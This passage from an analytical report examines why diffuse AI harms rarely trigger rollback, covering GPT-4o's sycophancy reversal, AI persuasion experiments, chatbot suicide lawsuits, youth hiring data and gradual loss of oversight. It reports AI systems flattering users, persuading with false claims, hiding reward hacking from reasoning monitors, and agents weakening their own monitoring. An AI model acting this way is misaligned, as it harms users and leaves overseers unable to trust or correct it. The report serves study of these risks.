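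The most common reason for withdrawal was the exposure of customers' data, followed by false answers and risk to the brand, according to the University of Georgia's *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents*. A data leak is closer to a discrete harm than a diffuse one, since it involves particular records and often particular customers. In 16% of cases, the company withdrew the agent because it could not work out what had gone wrong. Those companies acted without a full explanation, much as the Chinese authorities did after the robotaxi outage in Wuhan.

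The survey is reasonable evidence that business customers withdraw agents, often without a regulator or a public scandal prompting them. It is much weaker evidence about subtle errors, because a company can only react to failures it has noticed.

### When every error gets its own correction

Correcting mistakes one at a time can leave their common cause in place. Suppose 500 law firms use the same agent to review contracts, each firm reviews 400 contracts a year, and the agent misreads a certain clause in one contract out of every 1,000. The agent would make about 200 of these errors a year, an average of 0.4 per firm, and about 94% of firms would have one or none. Even if every firm caught and corrected every error, most would have no reason to suspect more than an isolated slip.

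Judges who deal with invented citations have the same problem that subpostmasters had with Horizon. Each judge rules on one filing, often without learning which tool produced it, so even 2,184 decisions cannot show whether one company's product is much worse than another's. If courts routinely asked for the tool's name and version, a list like Charlotin's could help answer that question, but it would also need figures on how many lawyers used each product.

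The dispute at Amazon was partly about whether there was a pattern. The original document grouped the incidents under AI-assisted changes, while Amazon has publicly described them as unrelated. The company may be right, because engineers use AI for so much of their work that many unrelated failures will involve it. To find out, Amazon would have to compare the failure rate of AI-assisted changes with that of similar changes made without AI.

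*If Anyone Builds It* describes the same weakness in the companies that build AI models. After the Apollo 1 fire in 1967, NASA's engineers could trace the probable cause to particular wires and materials, and they redesigned the spacecraft. When a model misbehaves, its developer usually retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without learning what produced it. That can protect most users, but the remaining cases will be more scattered and so harder to connect.

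### How persuasive AI is in experiments

The best evidence on AI persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI model about a neutral topic. The human persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000, and the debaters among them had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition.

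| Human persuaders | Shift they produced, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said in their place. The AI still led by 4.1 points. It lost its lead only when the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as a debater. Its messages normally averaged 294 words and arrived within a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54.

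The AI seems to have won by making more claims. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down, and the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants' sense that a partner had lied or made things up was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with the share of that partner's claims that were false.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised donations by about 21p over the control group, and professional canvassers raised them by about 7p.

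Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on the participants who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the conversation.

### From persuasive power to harm in use

None of this shows that AI is harming anyone. The researchers told the models to persuade, and donating to a children's charity is hardly harmful. Participants had agreed to take part, and their conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, a long time to hold a stranger's attention on a policy question. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that reach may matter more than skill, because the amount of persuasion people encounter varies far more than the effectiveness of the messages.

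The results show that manipulation could succeed without the target noticing, so users might not see an assistant as dishonest even if it steered them with false claims. A lasting shift of 1.9 points, though small for any one person, could matter in a close vote if it affected millions.

Such a shift would be measurable. If people's answers had a standard deviation of 30 points, a trial would need about 4,000 people in each group to detect it, by the same rule of thumb (16 × 30²/1.9²). An AI company could easily find that many users, but it would have to survey their opinions and either keep some of them away from the assistant or give them a different version.

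Manipulation has already happened outside the laboratory, with little chance of being discovered. Over several months in 2024 and 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted more than 1,000 AI-written comments on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Some comments were written in the voice of invented people, such as a trauma counsellor. The moderators learned of the study because the researchers told them afterwards. Reddit then banned the accounts and threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish.

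The disclosure turned months of unnoticed persuasion into a public event, as the exposure of the Tuskegee study had done for its hidden harms. A leaked instruction telling an assistant to favour a political party could have the same effect. Officials could identify a company, a date and an intention from it, and could act without estimating how many opinions had changed. The persuasion experiments give officials less to act on because they found the same ability in models from several companies, which does not indicate a defect in one product. No company is known to have withdrawn a model because of these experiments.

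### The reversal of the GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, because it had made the model sycophantic: it flattered users or agreed with them whether or not they were right. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a small change in its advice would have reached many people.

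The problem came from how OpenAI trained the update. In the last stage of training, a model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI had added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, and people tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this signal and several other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

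The company had tested the update in several ways before releasing it:

- Automated tests of skills and behaviour generally looked good, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy.
- Safety tests concentrated on harm by malicious users.
- In a trial with a small number of real users, people seemed to like the new version.
- Some of the expert testers who chatted with the model said it felt slightly off.

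OpenAI chose the trial's favourable numbers over the experts' impressions. The trial had measured whether users were pleased, and a flattering model is good at pleasing users.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April, and it reached everyone the next day. Users soon complained and shared examples online. One person who pretended to have an eating disorder asked for encouragement and got replies that celebrated hunger, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the standing instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours and ended the episode after five days.

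In a short explanation on 29 April, OpenAI blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback. The software developer Willison (2025) found this "relatively thin" and preferred OpenAI's second account, published on 2 May, which he compared to a good report on a service outage. In the second account, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let behavioural problems block a launch even when the metrics looked good.

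Like the withdrawal of Vioxx, the reversal is a counterexample to the literal claim that there is no rollback without a crash. OpenAI withdrew the update from hundreds of millions of users because of a general tendency in its answers, although nobody had shown that it had injured anyone.

Conditions for withdrawing the update were unusually favourable. The flattery was so extreme that one screenshot could demonstrate it, and anyone who doubted the screenshot could try a similar question. The change appeared within days of an update, so the cause was easy to identify. OpenAI also had the previous version ready and needed nobody's permission to restore it. Its account mentions both user feedback and internal signals, so it is impossible to say how much the screenshots contributed, but the formal measurements before launch had supported releasing the update.

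OpenAI might well have left a milder version of the same fault in place. The earlier GPT-4o was also somewhat sycophantic, and *If Anyone Builds It* says the problem continued in August 2025. OpenAI reversed the sudden, visible increase and left a lower level that was harder to demonstrate. The case therefore supports a narrower claim, that a diffuse harm can trigger a fast rollback if individual examples are striking enough to share. Examples of subtle errors often aren't, because a screenshot of a plausible wrong answer looks the same as one of a right answer.

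### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

Four months later, on 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. This time, many users protested the removal. They said they had lost a model whose warmth they valued, and some described it as a friend or partner. Within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. In January 2026 the company announced that it would remove GPT-4o again on 13 February, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so that could still be several hundred thousand people, and some of them campaigned to keep it.

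OpenAI was replacing an old product both times, so neither removal shows how users would react to one made for safety reasons. But both show that user pressure can work against a rollback. In Wilson's terms, the loss of GPT-4o would be concentrated among the people attached to it, while any benefit from removing a flattering model would be spread across users who might never notice it.

Users' attachment to GPT-4o is difficult to interpret. A lonely person may have benefited from a patient, friendly model, and OpenAI had no obvious right to decide otherwise. But if a model manipulates people by making them feel understood, those it affects most will be among its strongest defenders, and a satisfaction survey would count the harm as a benefit, as the trial before the April update did. The speed of withdrawal also mattered. Few users missed the April version, which they had known for only a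 few days, whereas GPT-4o had been available for more than a year by August.

### Lawsuits over chatbot users' suicides

Several families have sued AI companies after relatives who had confided in chatbots died by suicide. The alleged harm resembles sycophancy, since the families say the chatbots encouraged dependence and validated dangerous thoughts. But each case has an identifiable victim, a date, and a saved record of what the chatbot wrote.

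Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died in February 2024 after months of conversations with characters on Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to fictional personalities. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. Character.AI expressed its condolences, announced new safety features and argued in court that the US Constitution protected its chatbot's output as free speech. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the claims proceed despite that argument. The company barred under-18s from open-ended chats in November 2025, and in January 2026 it and Google, also a defendant, agreed to settle with Garcia and other families.

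Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died in April 2025. His parents found long conversations with ChatGPT on his phone and sued OpenAI in August. They allege that OpenAI's monitoring had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death. It said he had broken its terms of use, that he had been at risk before he started using ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had told him to seek help more than 100 times. The company acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. It introduced parental controls in September 2025.

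Raine died two weeks before the sycophantic update, so he had been using earlier versions of GPT-4o. OpenAI reversed that update in five days, although it had not been shown to hurt anyone, but kept GPT-4o available, with changes, for many months after the Raine lawsuit. Character.AI's restriction on minors was a rollback in the broad sense, but it came 21 months after Setzer's death. In both cases, an identifiable victim and date of death were not enough to produce a quick withdrawal. OpenAI could undo the April update while losing very little, whereas removing GPT-4o or closing a service to teenagers meant giving up something many customers wanted.

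The logs can prove that a chatbot gave a terrible answer, and a jury may reasonably hold a company responsible for that. But the logs cannot show whether the person would otherwise have lived, which is the hardest question. This is the problem of specific causation again, though a detailed conversation is much better evidence than an average risk across all users.

Totals are even less informative. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. This figure doesn't measure whether ChatGPT helps or harms them. At the world's average suicide rate of roughly 9 per 100,000 people a year, about 72,000 among 800 million people would die by suicide annually even if chatbots had no effect. A 1% increase would mean about 700 more deaths, too few to distinguish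 from normal yearly variation. Chatbots may also have persuaded some people to seek help, and those conversations don't lead to lawsuits.

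## Economic damage and the slow loss of human oversight

Employment is a fairer test than suicide of whether a trend alone can trigger a rollback. Payroll companies record millions of jobs every month, whereas normal yearly variation would hide a small effect of chatbots on suicide. Economists have concentrated on young workers because employers often give beginners the simple, well-defined tasks that AI does best.

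### The dispute over young workers' jobs

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tracks 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at a fixed set of US firms that use the payroll company ADP. It divides occupations into five groups by how exposed their tasks are to automation by language models. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the less exposed ones (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The gap had been 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers in the same occupations had no comparable gap.

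Firms mainly hired fewer young people. The rate at which young workers left or lost their jobs fell, at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. Total employment at these firms rose by about 6%, so there was no sign of widespread job losses.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested other explanations by comparing the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth and adjusting for other differences between them. The margins of error below are 1.96 times their standard errors.

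| Adjusted for | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 points | ±7 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points | ±8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 points | ±9 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 points | ±10 |
| All three | −8.0 points | ±11 |

Adjusting for education halves the gap, and chance could plausibly explain the rest. Whether to adjust is debatable. If AI replaces the kind of knowledge that universities teach, education is part of how AI causes the damage, and adjusting for it hides a real effect. But if the pandemic disrupted students' education, that disruption is a rival explanation for the gap, and the adjustment is right.

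Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was about 13 points among ADP's firms but about 2 points in the national American Community Survey, where the true gap could have been zero. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap.

Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, argue that remote work explains much of the decline in junior hiring, because beginners are harder to supervise and train at a distance and so less attractive to hire. The occupations that suit remote work are largely the ones exposed to AI (the two rankings have a correlation of 0.77). They analysed 243 million hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. When they modelled remote work and AI separately, a two-standard-deviation increase in exposure to either predicted a fall of about five percentage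 points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When they put both into one model, the effect of remote work remained, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran a similar model on the payroll records and found that AI exposure still predicted a fall in junior hiring. They suggest that their results differ from Lambert and Schindler's because the two studies used different data. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and classified jobs by seniority, whereas the payroll analysis used workers' ages.

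The timing gives some support to each side. The economist David Deming told OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT came out, which he thinks points to remote work as a cause. But some decline was likely anyway, because occupations exposed to AI had boomed during the pandemic. By November 2022 they had returned to their earlier position relative to other occupations, and the gap then widened for more than three years, which a simple return to normal would not explain.

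*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) used the US government's monthly household survey to measure unemployment among 22- to 25-year-olds who had a bachelor's degree and had left education. Unemployment in this group rises every summer, so the paper compared June to August 2026 with the same months in earlier years. It also compared the graduates with older graduates and with young people without degrees. It found no spike in unemployment among recent graduates. The rate was nearly two percentage points higher when it included people who wanted a job but were not actively looking, but this broader rate had not risen significantly either. TechRadar's *New data suggests recent grads aren't being hit by AI effect* reports that the group's average summer unemployment rate has been between 6.3% and 7.8% since 2022.

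This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in graduate employment, but weaker evidence against a small rise in unemployment. By the rule of thumb used for the money agent, detecting an increase from 7% to 8% would take about 11,000 graduates in each of the two summers (16 × 0.075 × 0.925/0.01²). The survey covers roughly 60,000 households a month, and only a small share of them include a recent graduate.

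The payroll gap and the flat unemployment rate can also both be right, because a graduate who cannot find programming work and takes a job in a shop counts as employed. At ADP's firms, growth in less exposed jobs left total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds only about 2% below its 2022 level. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) cites a Federal Reserve Bank of New York figure that 42% of recent graduates were underemployed (generally, working in a job that does not require a degree) in the second quarter of 2026. That rate was already around 40% before ChatGPT.

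In late November 2026, *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) still described the question as unresolved. Rost and Stephany surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms, who expected AI to reduce their hiring over the next two years, especially of beginners. Those expectations may prove correct, but they provide little evidence of what AI has already done.

Economists detected the employment gap while it was still widening, so this trend has passed the first of the four steps towards a rollback, but it has not clearly passed the second. AI probably contributed to the gap, but the evidence is consistent with its share being anything from very little to most of it, and none of these studies estimates how much particular products contributed. Despite this uncertainty, OECD's *AI Automation Shrinks Entry-Level Job Market for US College Graduates* (2025) labels the trend an "AI Incident",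 in an AI-generated entry that does not represent the organisation's official view. No company or government is known to have withdrawn an AI system because of the trend.

### Withdrawing a system that works as intended

Even proof that AI had caused the whole gap would not identify a faulty product. Suppose an accounting firm uses an agent to prepare tax returns and hires five trainees a year instead of ten. The agent fills in the forms correctly, the firm saves money and its clients may pay less. The five people who would otherwise have been hired never find out that they missed out on a job, which makes this an extreme case of concentrated benefits and diffuse costs.

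Developers also have no safe earlier version to restore. Last year's agent might replace fewer trainees because it makes more mistakes, but bringing those mistakes back would not be a repair. The harm depends on how employers use the product. In Brynjolfsson and colleagues' data, young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mostly used AI to automate tasks. It was flat or rising where people used AI to assist their work, and experienced workers in particular gained. The same model can be used in both ways, so withdrawing it would also take it from people whose jobs it improves.

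Restricting particular uses of AI fits this harm better, and Hollywood's writers won such a restriction without a crash or a measured loss. After a strike of nearly five months, the Writers Guild of America secured a contract in September 2023 that bars studios from requiring writers to use AI and from treating AI output as a writer's work when assigning credit. The writers had a union and could stop production, but people who have not yet been hired as trainee accountants have no union and cannot strike.

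Governments could also leave the agents in place and help the people who lose, for example by subsidising trainee jobs. If clients and firms gain more than would-be trainees lose, compensation could leave everyone better off than a rollback would, so a government that keeps the agents has not necessarily failed. But somebody has to pay the compensation, and a government unsure whether AI caused the losses can easily justify delaying. A late rollback would not give the trainees back the years of experience they missed.

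### Trading halts after the flash crash

Governments have found it much easier to write a stop rule for an economic harm that takes minutes than for a slower one. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of US shares fell by nearly 1,000 points, or about 9%, and recovered most of the loss before the market closed. Some shares briefly traded at a cent and others at $100,000.

The US regulators' report traced the fall to a fund's automated order to sell 75,000 stock-index futures (contracts to trade at a later date) worth about $4.1 billion. The fund's program set its selling pace by trading volume and ignored the price. As fast automated traders passed the contracts back and forth, volume rose and the program sold faster. The futures exchange's safeguard then paused trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover.

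Five weeks later, the Securities and Exchange Commission approved a rule requiring exchanges to stop trading any individual share in the S&P 500 index for five minutes if its price moved by 10% within five minutes. Starting in 2013, exchanges replaced this rule with one based on price limits that move with the market.

A trading halt depends only on the price, so the rule did not require anyone to establish the cause of the crash, which remained in dispute. In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he meant to cancel. Economists disagreed about how much difference he had made.

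The regulators acted after a visible shock, as their predecessors had when they introduced market-wide halts after the crash of October 1987. This supports the view that institutions adopt stop rules most readily after a sudden event has shown the need for them. But at least one safeguard, the five-second pause, was already in place when the 2010 shock came.

A similar rule for hiring would be difficult to design. A share price can be compared with its level a few minutes earlier, and a halt does investors little harm because trading soon resumes. Employment figures arrive months late, and a recession could trigger the rule even if AI wasn't the cause. A five-minute pause in using agents would also be too short to show whether hiring recovered. Halts can cause problems even in markets. The nearly 1,300 that exchanges imposed on 24 August 2015 made some investment funds harder to price.

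### How people might lose control gradually

Rost and Stephany ask how firms will develop the experienced workers they still value if AI does the tasks beginners used to learn from. Firms also expect these workers to check what AI produces. Some researchers fear a much broader loss of oversight, in which people gradually lose the ability to direct their own institutions.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this could happen without a rebellious AI or a sudden seizure of power. Their argument has six steps:

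1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas spread only if people repeat them.
2. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for people in more and more of these roles.
3. Competition penalises anyone who holds back. A company that insists on human managers may lose business to one that does not, and governments face similar pressure from rival states.
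4. Institutions that need people less have less reason to serve them. A strike has little force if the employer can run without the strikers.
5. The changes reinforce one another. Companies that grow rich through AI can lobby for laws that allow more automation, and AI-made media can make the result seem normal.
6. In the end people may be unable to reverse the process, although they never decided to give up control.

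States funded by oil revenue are a partial comparison. Some political scientists argue that rulers who do not depend on taxing their citizens can more easily ignore them.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, with an "accumulative" one. In the accumulative case, smaller harms from AI, including manipulation, surveillance, security breaches and economic disruption, interact and leave society less able to recover from shocks. A shock that a healthier society would have survived then causes an irreversible collapse. For example, after years of fabricated news, people might not believe emergency instructions during a cyberattack on the power grid, and the attack would do far more damage as a result.

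Kasirzadeh's account ends with a visible crash that could prompt a rollback, but the crash comes when institutions are least able to respond, and investigators might blame the cyberattack and overlook the years of damage before it. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, such a crash may never come.

### Whether people could take control back

Critics answer that people notice when institutions stop serving them, and that they have regained control before. Industrial workers in the nineteenth century began with few rights and won votes, unions and factory laws. The usual reply is that those workers had power because factories and armies needed them, and that AI could remove that need. This is reasonable, but it applies only once AI has replaced people on a very large scale. Until then, people keep much of their bargaining power and have time to use it.

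People also have sources of power other than work. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote and own property. People might also keep control of a largely automated economy through elections and shares. However, human judges, police and officials currently enforce pensioners' rights, and the gradual disempowerment argument is about what happens if AI takes over those jobs too.

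A further objection is that AI systems that reliably do what their users want could warn people that they are losing influence and help them organise against it. This would help most where people are unaware of the problem and less where competition drives it, since a manager who understands the danger may still automate because rivals are doing so.

Handing over a task does not necessarily mean losing control either. Airline passengers do not supervise the pilot, and a company may understand its wage bill better after automating it. Delegation becomes dangerous when people can no longer check the result or take the task back. Researchers cannot directly test the final steps of either argument, because those events have not happened, but they can measure whether people still check AI's work and can manage without it.

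### Writing code faster than people can review it

A programmer normally submits each change as a "pull request", which a colleague reads before it is merged into the product. In June 2025, the head of technology at a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double merged pull requests per person within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at the company and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

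The company came close to its target in the tenth month. By then it was labelling about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored, and each reviewer was handling about twice as many pull requests as before. Within months of the order, automated tools were reviewing more changes than people were, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment.

Yet the code did not become measurably worse. The rates at which engineers reversed changes or had to fix them after merging stayed flat. This is a reason for less alarm, because if reviewers had been approving much worse code, some of it should have failed and engineers should have had to undo it. Automated review may also be good enough to replace much of what people used to do.

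But these measures include only the faults that somebody found. Microsoft's July bug caused no major outage until November, so for four months it would have looked like a successful change. The number of faults can also rise while the rate stays flat. If 2% of changes are faulty, a company that makes 1,000 changes a month introduces 20 faults, and one that makes 2,000 introduces 40, with the same number of people to deal with them. He et al. also studied only one company, which had unusually good conditions for using AI and let its developers choose when to start.

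Evidence from public software projects is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines projects from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of changes with no trace of AI, and the rate was typically about eight points lower for changes with such traces. The difference disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few very prolific contributors accounted for it. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found a more serious shortfall on the code-sharing site GitHub, where most AI-generated pull requests received no review and AI agents dominated the reviews that did take place.

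Reviewers are also turning to AI. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that 79% of surveyed developers used it to understand pull requests or guide their reviews, but the results do not show that this eliminates the problem of volume. People and institutions are adapting, as critics of the gradual disempowerment thesis expect, but partly by handing more of the checking to AI.

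### Whether people can still do the work themselves

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) tested how well doctors who were used to AI performed colonoscopies without it. They followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced a system for highlighting possible growths on the screen. They compared procedures from the three months before its introduction with procedures from the three months after, all done without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 patients after it, a fall of 6 percentage points (plausible range 1.6 to 10.5).

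The doctors may have lost skill, but they may instead have been more tired or hurried, since the total number of colonoscopies, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients may also have had fewer growths to find. Three months seems a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of procedures, and the doctors may just have become less attentive after getting used to AI helping them spot growths. Attention might return within weeks, whereas a lost skill would require retraining.

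The result matters for rollback even if AI improves detection while it is in use. A hospital that withdraws a faulty system relies again on doctors working without it, and they may be worse at the task than before the system arrived. Any estimate of the harm from a rollback should use their current performance without AI.

The aviation industry noticed this problem and responded. In January 2013 the FAA urged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often, after an analysis of flight data found an increase in manual flying errors. It did not withdraw the autopilot. The agency had detailed records of how pilots flew, but few employers have similar records of the skills that office workers might lose to an AI agent.

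### When the monitoring tools get worse

People increasingly rely on software to watch AI agents, because the agents act too fast and too often for anyone to follow. Many models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they act, and one method has a second model check this text for signs of deception or of actions outside the task. The method depends on the text reflecting what drives the first model's behaviour.

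A 2025 OpenAI experiment showed how this can fail. Researchers penalised a model during training whenever its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat on programming tasks. The model kept cheating but largely stopped mentioning it in its reasoning.

OpenAI has said that its newest model's reasoning is harder to monitor. The company can therefore draw less reassurance when the monitor finds nothing wrong, though this does not mean that the model behaves worse. In October 2026 OpenAI also disclosed that some of its agents had weakened the monitoring meant to supervise them.

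### Harm to the people and tools that a rollback needs

The other three harms leave most of the means of responding to them intact. Vioxx damaged patients' hearts but did not impair statisticians' ability to analyse the trial. Wrong answers from an AI agent do not by themselves stop an auditor from counting them, and a fall in hiring does not make employment records less accurate. Manipulation is the closest to an exception, because manipulated users may defend the system.

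Loss of oversight can weaken all four steps from harm to rollback. Reviewers who no longer read the code miss faults, and staff who never learned how a process works cannot trace a failure to its source. Customers and officials who have forgotten how things were done before are less likely to demand a change. Even a manager who receives a clear warning may find that nobody can do the work without the system. OpenAI could pause its training in September 2026 because it noticed the incident that prompted the pause and could stop training without interrupting its customers' work.

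Even a moderate weakening of each step could have a large effect. If each of the four steps succeeded 70% of the time instead of 80%, the share of harms that lead to a rollback would fall from 41% to 24%. At 60%, it would be 13% (0.6⁴ ≈ 0.13). These percentages are illustrative. The decline would affect responses to every harm handled by the same people and tools, including crashes.

A slow loss of human oversight would be hard to see in the usual statistics. If a company's reviewers find half as many faults this year, its code may have improved or the reviewers may be checking less carefully. The company could find out by planting known faults and measuring what share the reviewers catch.

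Delay is a bigger problem here than with the other harms because it can make withdrawal itself harder. While Merck waited to withdraw Vioxx, more patients had heart attacks, but the company remained just as able to stop selling the drug. If an organisation waits ten years to take work back from its AI agents, the last people who knew how to do it may have retired.

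## Relying on rollback after the harm, and triggers that do not wait for it

Reactive rollback means deploying a system and withdrawing it if harm appears. Whether this is sensible depends largely on how much harm builds up before the withdrawal.

### What waiting costs

A simple model gives a rough figure:

harm before reversal = harm per day × (days to detect + attribute + decide + reverse)

Here, the time taken to decide includes the time it takes for pressure to build. Suppose 100 million people use an AI agent every day, and it causes one serious loss, such as a ruinous tax mistake, per million user-days, or 100 losses a day. If the provider reverses the fault within two weeks, 1,400 people will have suffered a loss. If reversal takes six years, the median delay found for medicines, the total is about 219,000.

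Saving a day at any step prevents 100 losses, but most of the days that could be saved are in the slowest step. If detection takes five of the six years, halving that time prevents about 91,000 losses, while halving a two-week decision period prevents 700.

The model uses a constant rate of harm. If use of the agent grew steadily from nothing to 100 million people over the six years, the total harm would be half as large. The rate could also fall as users learned which tasks not to give the agent, or rise as they stopped checking its work.

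Rolling back a system also tends to take longer as people come to depend on it. The Post Office, for example, expects to remove the last of Horizon by 2030, 11 years after the High Court found it faulty. If rolling back the agent took one extra day for every ten days it had been in use, a fault confirmed after six years would take another seven months to remove and would cause about 22,000 more losses in that time.

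The model behind the agent may also be replaced before evidence about it arrives. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, puts the median time a model spends at the top of its capabilities index at about seven weeks. Evidence such as missed debt payments can take three months to appear. Many customers keep using a model after it loses the top position. But if a provider switches everyone to a sound successor after seven weeks, the harm ends at about 4,900 losses without anyone deciding on a rollback. If the successor has an equally harmful fault, the losses continue at 100 a day, and each new finding concerns a model that few people still use. A regulator would then have to act on the provider's whole service or its methods.

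### The case for reactive rollback

OpenAI has argued that releasing AI broadly is one of the better ways to make it safe. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes an essay by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who want society to build "resilience", the ability to withstand disruptions caused by AI and recover from them quickly. They compare this with making cars safer through better roads, seat belts and traffic laws, which did not require anyone to stop driving.

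The comparison is partly fair, since few people would now wish that governments had banned cars until they were safe. But correction was slow. Cars had been on American roads for more than half a century when Congress passed the vehicle safety law of 1966.

A stronger argument for reactive rollback is that waiting for proof of safety also harms people. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new agent causes 100 more losses a day than it prevents, and a 90% chance that it prevents 50 more than it causes. A 90-day trial before release would, on average, fail to prevent 4,050 losses (0.9 × 50 × 90). Releasing the agent at once would cause an average of 10 losses a day (0.1 × 100) until someone reversed it. The expected losses are equal if reversal takes 405 days. On these numbers, a provider that can find and reverse a harmful agent in less than about 13 months should release it first, while one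 that would need six years should hold the trial. The calculation favors the trial by assuming that the trial always finds the fault.

Slow harms also leave more time for correction than sudden ones. An agent that gives slightly worse advice will not do a country serious damage in its first month, so officials can wait for better data and compensate people later. The case for waiting is weaker when the damage is hard to undo, as with CFCs in the atmosphere or a workforce that has lost the skills its job requires.

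An update fixes many faults better than a withdrawal does. OpenAI reduced GPT-4o's flattery within hours by changing its standing instructions, and Anthropic brought Fable 5 back with a new filter. Providers need to be able to make such corrections under any policy, because tests before release will always miss something. The main difficulty with diffuse harms is that nobody may notice them, and then the number of days in the model has no limit.

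### What the law counts as an incident

Legal duties to report incidents could shorten detection, but only for events that meet the legal definition. The EU AI Act's "serious incident" requires a death or one of the other serious outcomes described earlier. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable AI models, uses the term "critical safety incident". As Sidhu and colleagues set out, this covers four kinds of event:

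- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury
- harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

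California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. New York has adopted California's definition of a critical safety incident.

| Diffuse harm | "Serious incident" (EU) | "Critical safety incident" (California) |
|---|---|---|
| Subtle errors | Only if an error leads to a listed outcome, such as serious injury | Almost never |
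| Manipulation | Possibly, if it breaches rules that protect fundamental rights | Only if the model deceives its own developer |
| Economic damage | Unlikely if employers just hire fewer people | No |
| Loss of oversight | Not until a listed outcome follows | Yes if a model subverts its developer's controls and adds to catastrophic risk; no if people hand over tasks |

The EU definition includes harm that a system leads to "directly or indirectly", which leaves room to argue over whether many small contributions count. California's fourth category is unusual because it does not require any harm to have happened.

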